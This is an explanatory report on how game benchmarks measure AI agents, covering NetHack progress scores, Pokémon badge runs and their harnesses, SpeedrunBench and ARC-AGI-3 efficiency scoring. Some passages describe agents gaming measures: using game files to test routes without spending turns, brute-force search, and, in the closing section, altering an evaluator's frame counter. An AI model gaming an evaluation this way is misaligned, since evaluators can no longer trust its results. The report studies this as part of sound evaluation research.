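The human probabilities are also doubtful because agents do not play quite the same game. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, an ICLR blog post, argues that limits on what agents can observe and do in the test environment keep them from much of NetHack's complexity. An agent that can't use some of the tools human winners rely on has a lower chance of winning from a given level than they do, even if it arrives equally strong.

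### Progress without depth

A measure that rewards experience as well as depth still has some of the original problem with points. The evidence comes from Cupiał and colleagues, who compared two ways for a language model to control the game. In one, the model chooses single commands, such as a step or a kick. In the other, it chooses from 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring or fighting, and a program carries out the individual steps. They also trained two small models by reinforcement learning, using the change in game score as the reward. These are the averages for one of them, Qwen-3.5-4B.

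| Qwen-3.5-4B | Game score | BALROG progress (%) | Deepest dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single commands, before training | 36.3 | 0.29 | 1.17 |
| Single commands, after training | 334.9 | 1.94 | 1.54 |
| Skills, before training | 215.9 | 1.49 | 2.45 |
| Skills, after training | 674.5 | 4.36 | 5.51 |

Training raised the score of the agent using single commands about ninefold, to 335 points, but the agent still descended only about half a dungeon level on average. At 50 points per level, depth accounts for only about 27 of those points. The agent's BALROG progress also rose, and ended above that of the untrained agent with skills, which went almost a full level deeper. The trained agent's lead presumably comes from experience levels, since BALROG counts either dungeon level or experience level, whichever gives the higher progress value.

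The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, shows a weaker version of the same pattern. When trained on single commands, it scored more points than the untrained model with skills (203 against 178) and made about the same BALROG progress (1.54% against 1.59%), but its average depth was about one level shallower (1.46 against 2.48).

Training on points does not always keep an agent near the entrance. With skills, Qwen-3.5-4B reached an average depth of 5.51 on the same reward, and all three measures rose together. Going down was probably easier to discover when a single choice could explore a level or take the stairs. Games were also limited to 5,000 steps, which is too short to show what the agents would do in a full game. Still, the comparison shows that an agent can raise its BALROG progress considerably while hardly descending, so depth is worth reporting separately.

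### Telling weak agents apart

In 2024, *BALROG* tested 13 models on text descriptions of NetHack. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%, and seven models averaged exactly zero. Under the scoring rule, an agent gets zero if it never goes below dungeon level 1 or rises above experience level 1. Models often walked out of the dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game at once. An agent that survived for thousands of turns on the first level without gaining an experience level would also have scored zero.

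The small averages above zero were also fragile, and a ranking of these models would have depended mainly on which ones had one decent game. Each model played five games, and three models had an average equal to its standard error, such as 0.37 ± 0.37. With five scores that can't be negative, this happens only when four of them are zero. The best single game came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also received images. It reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4, and by the same reasoning that game scored about 2.4%.

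Results from Cupiał and colleagues suggest that points are only slightly better than BALROG progress for comparing weak agents, even though points register every kill and every piece of gold. They ran 64 games for each untrained small model. With single commands, Llama-3.1-8B had a BALROG progress of 0.12 ± 0.05 and a game score of 22.0 ± 2.9, while Qwen-3.5-4B had a progress of 0.29 ± 0.08 and a score of 36.3 ± 6.5. On either measure, the gap between the models is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence that Qwen was better. The game score captures smaller differences in play, but it also varies more from game to game.

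Larger differences are clear even when progress is near zero. Across 14 untrained models, skills raised average BALROG progress from 0.69% to 1.98%, game score from 84 to 318, and depth from 1.19 to 2.88. A figure as small as 2% can therefore be meaningful, depending on how it compares with the variation between games, and five games are usually too few to judge that.

Such figures are still hard to picture. Cupiał and colleagues also counted how often GPT-5 reached particular places. With skills, it reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of games and the Gnomish Mines in 47%, compared with only 3% for each with single commands. For agents that rarely survive the opening, early milestones like these give a clearer comparison than an estimated chance of winning the game.

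### Results in 2026

The main score on the *BALROG* leaderboard averages results from all the benchmark's environments, most of them far easier than NetHack, so a model can rank high without playing NetHack well. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the individual NetHack games released with the leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra had the highest result, reaching 20.61% in the best of its five games. That is more than eight times the best result from 2024.

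The leaderboard's standard agent sees its last 16 observations and has no tools. Fox and colleagues instead used coding agents, which can write and run programs, and gave them a searchable log of everything that had happened. With GPT-5.6, their best first game reached 25.66%. They then let each agent play five games in a row and keep the log throughout. The best game in these series reached 40.8% with GPT-5.6 and 37.9% with Kimi K3.

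These records count only the best game, and the best of five games will usually beat a single game even if the agent learns nothing in between. A fairer test of the log is to compare the best game in each series with and without it. GPT-5.6's best game averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, while Kimi K3's averaged 11.3% and 5.1%. The log therefore roughly doubled the result for both models, which repeated attempts alone can't explain.

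The 40.8% is harder to compare with human play because all five games in a series used the same random seed, so at least part of the dungeon was probably familiar to the agent by the later games. The human players whose games BALROG's probabilities are based on faced a new dungeon each time.

Researchers could test those probabilities by collecting games in which agents reach a level worth, for example, 25%, and counting how many end in ascension. If the human figures hold for agents, about a quarter should. Fox and colleagues report no wins, but this barely tests the figures, because few of their games reached such a level and each had a limit of 20,000 actions, which would have cut many winning games short.

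## What do badges and milestones in Pokémon measure?

A player who loses a battle in Pokémon Red returns to the last place where they healed their team and loses half their money, but keeps every badge. An agent can therefore play badly for months and still become champion, whereas one mistake in NetHack can end a game permanently. The ability to recover from losses helped make Pokémon a popular public test of language models, but it also makes badges harder to interpret.

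The trend began in February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and published how far the model got in Pokémon Red. David Hershey of Anthropic ran a livestream called ClaudePlaysPokemon, and Joel Zhang soon started a similar one with Google's Gemini. The game suits slow models because battles are turn-based and little happens until the player presses a button. Viewers can easily follow progress by counting the badges, which come in a mostly fixed order. After the eighth badge, the player faces the Elite Four, a run of four increasingly difficult trainers, as TechRadar's *I'm a massive Pokémon fan and now I'm obsessed with AI models* explains. A full game usually takes a language model tens of thousands of steps.

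Earning a badge often takes more than winning a battle. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the third gym requires the player to use Cut, a move that clears small trees, and to solve a puzzle with hidden buttons. An agent with the third badge must have done all of this, but if an agent lacks the badge, the badge count doesn't show which part it failed.

### The runs of 2025 and 2026

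*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) lists several of the public runs and argues that the differences between them made meaningful comparison impossible. The table adds some later runs. Victory Road is the last cave before the Elite Four, and a player needs all eight badges to reach it.

| Model | Game | How far it got | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | 3 badges | About 35,000 actions |
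| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Finished | 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Finished | 406.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | Red | Finished | 6,470 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Victory Road | Roughly 200,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Victory Road | About 30,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Finished | Steps not comparable |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Finished | Not published |

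Readers can't use the last column to rank even the models that finished, because hours depend on how fast a model responds, and a step can be one button press or a long sequence of them.

*Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini's second run took half as long as its first, but the second run used a newer version of the model and had all of Zhang's harness improvements from the start. He didn't change them during the run. Some of the difference may also have been luck, since each version played only once.

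The Claude runs show that a badge count can leave out large differences in how long each part of the game took. When an analysis of Claude Opus 4.5's run appeared in late 2025, the model was stuck in Silph Co., a multi-floor office building. To get through, the player needs a Card Key that lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that Opus 4.5 thought items on the ground were worthless and often mistook the key for a person. The model had taken 29,000 steps to reach the building, and it spent just over 50,000 more there before it picked up the key for no clear reason. A mansion later in the game took another 112,000 steps because the model couldn't work out which switches moved which barriers. The Safari Zone, which viewers had expected to be the worst obstacle, took only 8,000 steps, thanks partly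 to good notes.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, less than a sixth of the number Opus 4.5 needed. Both models then got stuck on the same puzzles, which involve pushing boulders onto switches. They tie on badges and on the last place reached, so only the step count shows how much better Opus 4.6 played. That comparison is rough, because Hershey changed the harness fairly often.

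Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. The follow-up attributes this mainly to better vision, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches. A reader who had watched the runs disagreed in a comment, arguing that Opus 4.6 had noticed the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as decoration, which would be a failure of reasoning more than of vision. Finishing the game is consistent with both explanations, so the milestone can't show which is right.

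Hershey had also given Opus 4.7 tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and had let it press more buttons in one step. He had removed other help, including a second Claude that criticised the first one's play. The follow-up says the new tools probably did not decide the outcome, but it reports no run of an older model with the new harness, and a full game is expensive to repeat. *On getting unstuck* attributes the final success to gradual improvement in several abilities, including memory and spatial reasoning, with no clear turning point. The milestone record still shows a sudden change from "stuck in Victory Road" to "finished", because a small gain was enough to clear the last obstacle.

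Claude Fable 5 needed less help. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone, without maps or navigation aids. Anthropic didn't publish the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts. The replication used a harness of about 800 lines that gave the model only the current screenshot, its own notes and periodic summaries of what it had done. Fable 5 earned the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The author extrapolated that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost thousands of dollars, but didn't run one. The replication supports Anthropic's claim for the opening of the game, but it is weaker evidence about caves and towers like the ones that stopped earlier models.

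By late 2026, finishing Pokémon no longer distinguished the leading models. The opening could still distinguish models that played from screenshots; Kimi K3, for example, failed to earn the first badge in the test by Fujinuma and colleagues. A badge count can't show any difference between agents that have all eight. For stronger models, evaluators have turned to games with adjustable difficulty. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models win over 90% of games of this card-based adventure at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest.

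### What the harness contributes

A player has to read the screen, keep track of where they are, find a route and remember what to do next. A harness can do part or all of each task for the model, so a badge doesn't necessarily show that the model can do these tasks itself.

Reading the screen was an early difficulty. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well on tests with real-world images but struggled with the raw pixels of the Game Boy. The harness therefore read text from the game's memory and gave it to the model directly. Zhang's own account, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), lists further help:

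- A grid over each screenshot, with the player's position and details of the map from the game's memory.
- A text map of every area explored so far, which filled in as the agent moved.
- A "pathfinder", another copy of Gemini that planned routes through mazes.
- A copy of Gemini with instructions for solving the boulder puzzles in Victory Road.
- A copy that reviewed recent play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next.

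The suggestions in the last item came from what Gemini had learned in training, not from an outside guide, and were often wrong. Zhang says he gave only one specific hint during the first run, which was to talk to a certain character twice because of a bug in the game.

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compared the two streams in April 2025, when Gemini was far ahead after about 68,000 actions and Claude had used about 215,000. This doesn't establish that Gemini was the better player, because both models were poor at reading the screen and Gemini's harness gave it more detailed labels and a text map. For this reason, Zhang asked people not to treat the streams as a benchmark. He also defended the map, arguing that people build one in their heads as they play and language models could not yet do the same. That defence is fair if the aim is to test whether a system built around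 Gemini can finish the game, but not if the aim is to test whether Gemini can keep track of where it is, since the map supplies that information.

More help doesn't always lead to more progress. *Research Notes* tested three models with a harness based on Hershey's, and Claude almost never used its navigation tool. Karten and colleagues found that access to a Pokémon wiki sometimes made their agent worse, because it found contradictory information or followed advice for a different version of the game. They left the wiki out of their tests. Readers therefore need a log of the run, as well as a list of the available tools, to tell how much an agent relied on them.

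The name of a harness can also be misleading. The Fable 5 replication examined nine open-source harnesses for Pokémon. Some that supposedly relied on vision also gave the model coordinates from the game's memory, and one never sent the model the screenshot. Only one harness used screenshots alone, and it had no memory, so its runs stopped at 100 turns.

Evaluators can learn more by removing help and checking whether the agent still succeeds. Gemini finished Pokémon Blue again in early 2026 without the text map or the helpers for paths and boulders, according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*. It could still write its own Python programs to find routes. This blurs the boundary between model and harness, because a pathfinding program is evidence of the model's ability only if the model wrote it.

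### Jev's complete game

Jev, which finished Pokémon Red in September 2026, is an extreme example of an agent that relied heavily on its harness. It is a decision model that picks from a list of options the harness gives it. Unlike a language model, it can't write a plan or describe the screen. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that Jev took under a week to finish the game and that Claude Opus 5 gave it guidance when it got stuck.

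Mathiesen, the developer, says in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The line also advertises his company's product, which guides people through software, so he had a reason to stress the guide's importance. But the claim fits the system's design, in which a preset guide set the next objective and pathfinding code found the route.

In Silph Co., for example, Opus 4.5 spent over 50,000 steps because it did not know that it needed the Card Key on the floor. A guide can reduce that problem to one instruction, "get the Card Key", and pathfinding code can then plan a short route to it. Jev still has to choose well in the battles along the way. Both agents get credit for the same milestone when they get past the building, but only Opus 4.5 had to search.

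A program that read the game's memory would confirm all eight of Jev's badges. The badges show that the guide, the pathfinding code, Jev and Claude Opus 5 can finish the game together, but not how much Jev contributed. An evaluator could estimate Jev's contribution by replacing only Jev with a program that picks at random from the same options. If the random program earned six badges, the rest of the system would account for most of Jev's eight, but if it never beat the first gym leader, Jev's choices clearly mattered.

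### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues tried to separate models from harnesses in the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS 2025. In one track, agents battled each other. The other, Speedrunning, used the opening of Pokémon Emerald and had 15 milestones, from the player's home town to victory over Roxanne, the first gym leader. The organisers stopped there to keep costs down, since even this part takes thousands of steps.

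The organisers ranked entries by the share of milestones reached, and ranked those that reached all 15 by time. Each agent received images of the screen and basic facts about its team, such as levels and health, but no information about items or the state of puzzles. The organisers also described each system along five dimensions: how it represents the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it receives, and whether anyone had trained the model further for the task.

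Six of the 22 teams with valid entries reached every milestone. The table compares some of these teams with human players and with the organisers' tests of different models using the same harness.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym (h:min) |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 0:18 |
| Heatz, the winning team | 0:40 |
| Average human player | 1:22 |
| Fastest team using only a language model and a harness | 1:29 |
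| Gemini 3 Flash, organisers' harness (average) | About 2:24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, organisers' harness (range) | 6:25 to 20:45 |

All of these players reached a milestone score of 100%, but in very different ways. The Heatz team had a language model divide the route into small goals and write a script for each. They then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The runners-up also used reinforcement learning, with rewards that depended on the milestones, so the milestones both shaped their agent's training and measured its progress. These results show how well a system can play this route after training for it, but they are weak evidence of how it would play an unfamiliar part of the game.

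The harness made the largest difference. Leading models with no harness achieved close to 0%, wandering aimlessly or repeating failed actions. General-purpose coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, also struggled, often because they misjudged how far they had got. The same models succeeded with the organisers' harness, which had a route planner, a memory for discoveries and a separate agent that checked whether each objective was complete.

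Fable 5's later success with a minimal harness is consistent with this result. Its harness in the replication had no map or route planner, but it did preserve notes and summaries, which a model needs in some form to remember anything over thousands of steps. The two results together suggest that stronger models can do without some kinds of help, but not yet without memory.

Giving every model the same harness is a clear improvement on comparing livestreams, but it doesn't measure the model alone. A harness that finds routes will help a model with poor spatial reasoning more than one whose main weakness is battles, so another harness could change the ranking. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect the model and the harness together.

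Claude Sonnet 4.5's times also show that a single run can be misleading. With the same model and harness, its slowest run over a short part of the game took more than three times as long as its fastest. Gemini's times of 813 and 406.5 hours differ by only a factor of two.

Later work on the benchmark tested whether a model could build the harness itself. In *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and revised its own tools and helper agents during play. For roughly the first 80% of the benchmark, its harnesses were at least as efficient as one that experts had built. Freezing such a harness and reusing it in a new run made progress in the early game up to 20% faster but worsened performance in harder parts. The ability to keep revising the harness apparently mattered more than any particular version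 of it.

### Progress that cannot be lost

Some critics think that even a fair comparison of badges would be weak evidence of how well agents handle long tasks. A player can't lose a badge or undo a victory over a gym leader, and each success opens the way to the next obstacle. An agent with a reasonable chance of getting past each obstacle by luck will therefore finish eventually if it keeps trying. On this view, the game supplies the long-range plan, and the agent only has to solve a series of short, separate problems.

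A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a game has eight obstacles and an agent has a 10% chance of passing each one per attempt. If it keeps its progress, it needs ten attempts per obstacle on average, or 80 in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs eight successes in a row. The average number of attempts for n successes in a row, each with probability p, is

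(1/pⁿ − 1) / (1 − p)

which comes to about 111 million here. The same agent would finish the first game fairly quickly and would almost certainly never finish the second.

Some public runs fit the objection well. Opus 4.5 escaped from Silph Co. by picking up an item it had ignored for weeks. Opus 4.6 solved its first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. In 2014, according to Popverse, a crowd of Twitch viewers finished a Pokémon game in just under 400 hours with inputs that looked random. Gemini's second run took about as long, although the people in the crowd mostly wanted to make progress and could enter commands much faster than a language model.

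However, an agent that keeps its badges can still lose other progress. GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red* describes how Claude spent dozens of hours looking for the way out of Cerulean City, got through the house that leads out, then jumped down a ledge and trapped itself again. In Victory Road, using the move Dig to leave the cave resets the boulder puzzles. Earlier Claude models repeatedly lost progress in caves this way. Opus 4.7 avoided the problem partly by luck, because it had thrown away the item that teaches Dig. Within such an obstacle, an agent needs several successes in a row, as in the second game of the calculation.

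The protection also helps only if the agent has a realistic chance of passing the next obstacle. Opus 4.6 kept all eight badges but spent months in Victory Road without getting out. Trying every tile worked for the first puzzle, but each later puzzle had more possibilities to try.

Players have to do some of the planning themselves. Opus 4.5 left the Safari Zone without an item it needed to obtain Strength, the move that pushes boulders. It could play for a long time before this mattered, but then had to work out what was missing and go back for it. It found the way quickly using notes it had made much earlier. This took modest long-range planning, which a series of separate problems would not have required.

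The objection is weakest against comparisons between agents, because all of them have the same protection from their mistakes. Zhang ran Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro side by side in his harness on Pokémon Crystal, which has 16 badges. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro earned all 16 and beat the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro earned four. This was a single race, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to luck.

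The objection is stronger against the claim that finishing Pokémon shows an agent can manage a long project. With no limit on steps, finishing mainly shows that the agent and its harness could eventually get past every obstacle. A step limit strengthens the claim because it leaves less room for trial and error. An evaluator could go further and restart the game after every defeat, but this would also remove the agent's chance to learn from mistakes. Opus 4.7, for example, lost a close battle to the last opponent, bought healing items, and won when it came back.

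## What can speed and efficiency show that milestones cannot?

Once all agents reach a milestone, it can't show which is better. Researchers call a measure saturated when the best agents score at or near its maximum. Speed can often still distinguish between them. Fujinuma and colleagues tested models on playing Pokémon from screenshots, and three earned the first badge, so those three tie on badge count. *SpeedrunBench* also counts the frames each one needed. A frame is one refresh of the screen, and the Game Boy draws just under 60 per second.

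| Player | Frames to the first badge | Approximate game time | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | About 40,435 | 11 min | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 min | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 283,474 | 79 min | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 min | 11.8 |

The human record comes from speedrunning, where people compete to finish a game as fast as possible under agreed rules. All three models were clearly much slower than the record, but their order is less certain because there is only one time for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5's times in the PokéAgent Challenge varied by slightly more than the gap between Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 here.

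Speed also can't rank agents that never finish. Kimi K3 has no completion time for the first badge, so an evaluator still needs milestones to describe its run. A total time doesn't explain why an agent was slow, either. It may have got lost, fought too many battles or struggled with menus. Recording the time at each milestone at least shows where the delay occurred.

### Editing a run instead of playing it

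Speedrunners replay a game many times, looking for places to save time. SpeedrunBench imitates this in two of its three settings. In the third, live setting, which produced the times above, the agent looks at the screen and chooses its next few inputs. In the other two, it writes a whole run in advance as a list of inputs, one per frame. A program replays the list and reports how many frames the run took to reach the goal, or how far it got if it fell short. The agent then revises the list, usually over 200 turns. In one of these settings it starts from a slow run that works, and in the other it builds a run from nothing.

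The nine games include platform games, racing games, role-playing games, a maze and Civilization. No model reached the human record in any of them, and the best average time was more than twice the record. The models did best on short platform levels. In Pokémon, where they started from Opus 5's live run, none saved more than 1%. Long runs are hard to edit because one bad change can ruin everything after it.

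Starting from a working run usually held the agents back. On the first level of SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario, seven models edited a run of 9,498 frames that GPT-5.6-sol had produced in live play. All seven edited runs finished within 12% of the original run's time. Six of the models also tried to build a run from scratch. Five succeeded, and their new runs were about four to five times as fast as the ones they had edited.

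### Measuring the model or its search

In these experiments, an agent could test only one run per turn. Fujinuma and colleagues then repeated the SuperTux editing task but let the agents test up to 200 candidate runs per turn before submitting one. The table gives the number of frames taken to reach the goal for the four models they compared.

| Model | Built from nothing, 1 test per turn | Edited, 1 test per turn | Edited, up to 200 tests per turn |
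|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| GLM 5.2 | Did not finish | 8,887 | 2,228 |

With the extra tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's edited run became five times as fast and came within 7% of the human record. Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that these models need such feedback to escape a slow starting run. But the fivefold gain overstates the value of the extra tests for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Working from scratch with one test per turn, it had already finished the level in 1,918 frames, and up to 40,000 tests improved on that by only 4%. GLM 5.2 benefited more, since it never finished the level from scratch.

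The order of the models also reversed. GLM 5.2 had the fastest edited run with one test per turn and the slowest with 200, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from slowest to fastest. The differences with one test per turn are small and may be due to chance. Still, a finishing time reflects both the model and the number of runs the model could test, so evaluators should report that number with the time.

A fairly weak player can look excellent if it gets enough attempts. On the first level of Super Mario Land, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the human record after testing 220,000 runs over about 114 hours. Its best run lasts about 39 seconds, so a person replaying the level for 114 hours without a break would have time for fewer than 11,000 attempts.

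As with Jev, a comparison with random choices would help. If random edits with the same number of tests also reached about 1,900 frames in SuperTux, the search would explain most of the result. Limiting the official tests doesn't always limit the search. In one version of the maze game Astray, agents had access to the game's files, so they could simulate the maze and test routes without using a turn.

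### Counting actions against a human baseline

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, measures efficiency by counting actions. Each game is a series of levels on a grid of coloured cells, and nothing happens until the player acts. The player uses some actions to learn how the game works and the rest to win it.

A 2025 preview of the benchmark ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game. The top two entries tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination by chance.

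The full benchmark penalises this kind of search. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, defines the score for a completed level as

level score = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

Here, a is the number of actions the agent took and h is a human baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0. The report's printed equation also squares the cap, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.

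A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because the early levels are easy. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The following invented example has five levels, so the weights add up to 15.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent L's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
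| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Agent L scores 6.46 / 15, or 43%. The most it could have scored is 10 / 15, or 67%, because it completed only the first four levels. An agent M that completed all five levels but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score only 25%, although it finished the game and L did not. An evaluator who mainly cares whether agents finish would rank M above L.

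To save money, the Foundation stops an agent that uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since completing a level that slowly earns at most 4%. The effect on that level's score is small, but the agent also loses the chance to play later levels, which count for more and which it might have played efficiently.

The baseline comes from tests in which ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Until April 2026, it was the second-best player's action count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that the change reduced the effect of luck on individual levels. Suppose five people complete a level in 12, 18, 30, 34 and 50 actions. The old baseline is 18 and the new one is 30, so the score of an agent that takes 36 actions rises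 from 25% to 69%.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch in March 2026, the four leading models that the Foundation tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only on one of two setups. Most of the later scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the 70.3%.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
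|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

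OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that the standard setup made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported a larger gain in percentage points with GPT-6 Astra on hidden games.

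An agent that forgets what it has learned may need extra actions to relearn it, so measures of action efficiency are especially sensitive to memory. ARC Prize now reports results from both a standard and an adapted setup. The standard setup compares models under the same conditions, and the comparison includes how well they take notes, while the adapted setup is closer to how people use the models.

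A score of 100% does not represent an average person's performance. The baseline leaves out people who failed the level, while an agent that fails gets 0. From the public gameplay logs, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, objects that the scoring punishes play below human level and hides play above it, so that it comes close to a pass-or-fail measure. The scores of 8, 30 and 63% in the table show that it still separated models while they were improving. But ARC Prize found that a leading model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as people do. In that case, most of the differences may come from how many levels the models solved, and a simple count of completed levels might have ranked them in much the same order.

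The second part of the objection is stronger, because the efficiency score had itself become saturated. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A future model that took half as many actions as Astra would score almost no higher, because the score can't go above 100%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon were also above 97%. The action counts behind the score could still separate these models.

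Fujinuma and colleagues argue that speedrunning resists saturation because a faster run may always be possible. Proving that a time is the best possible would require ruling out every alternative. In practice, though, the gains near a record become tiny. The researchers gave GPT-5.6-sol a near-optimal run of Super Mario Brothers that people had made with software tools in 2003. After 200 turns, the model had cut three of the run's 18,834 frames. Speedrunners have published faster runs since 2003, so the model may have seen some of the improvements during training.

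### Computation and luck

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can think for any length of time, or write programs to plan its moves, without losing points. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this "zero-cost internal computation". The Foundation chose to count actions because they show how much experience an agent needs to learn something new. This makes sense for tasks where trying things out is slow or dangerous, but the number of actions is a poor measure of total cost.

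GPT-6 Astra used actions more efficiently than the human testers but cost far more. Its 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or about $340 per game if it played each of the 55 hidden games once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

More reasoning did not always raise the score. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting, 35.2% with reasoning turned off, and 17.5% at the low setting. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Preserving what the model had worked out apparently mattered more than how long it reasoned before each move.

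ARC Prize also tested Astra in the harness of Fox and colleagues, which lets the model run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

Evaluators can limit computation as well as count actions. The ARC Prize competition, for example, restricts hardware and time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours. Frieder designed the agent for this competition, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score from an unprepared model would be. The score does show that efficient play in these games doesn't require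 thousands of dollars per run.

Luck is harder to remove. Random play has a 1 in 355 chance of completing the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game, which is one reason the first level counts for so little. Speedrunning records also depend partly on luck, since each is the best of many attempts. A model's single live run would probably look slow compared with such a record even if the model played as well as the record holder does on an average day.

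Agents that edit a recorded run can keep lucky results. SpeedrunBench always replays a run from the same starting state, so the same inputs always have the same result. If an opponent happens to miss an attack, it will miss every time those inputs are replayed, and the agent can build the rest of the run around that miss. The same inputs might fail if the game started from a different random state.

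Speed can also be a poor measure when the goal doesn't require good play. For Civilization, SpeedrunBench counts the frames needed to reach turn 10. The fastest way to get there is presumably to end each turn immediately, which is a poor strategy for the game as a whole.

### When is a glitch a skill?

A glitch is a fault in a game that lets a player do something the designers did not intend, such as walking through a wall. Speedrunners use many glitches, and finding a new one can take a deep understanding of how the game works. One player discovered a major glitch in Super Mario Brothers about 40 years after its release. Developers have removed some exploits and deliberately kept others.

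Speedrunners handle the disagreement by keeping separate records for different rules. The Pokémon record in SpeedrunBench comes from a category that forbids glitches, so it is a reasonable comparison for models that play normally. The Mario Kart 64 record uses a shortcut that skips most of the track, while every model drove the whole way round. The gap between the record and the models' times therefore reflects both how well the models drive and whether they found the shortcut.

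Whether a glitch counts as skill depends on the rules and on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the task is to finish as fast as possible by any sequence of button presses, an agent that finds a way through a wall has done the task well. If the evaluator is using completion time to measure how well the agent navigates a cave, an agent that uses a glitch to skip the cave has gamed the metric, even if it broke no rule, and its time doesn't measure navigation.

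Where the agent learned the glitch also matters. Detailed guides describe many glitches in famous games, so an agent that uses one of these glitches may only be remembering a guide. Finding a glitch in an unfamiliar game is much better evidence of exploration. Exploiting a fault in the evaluator's own software is different from using a glitch in the game, because an agent that alters the frame counter has not played any faster.

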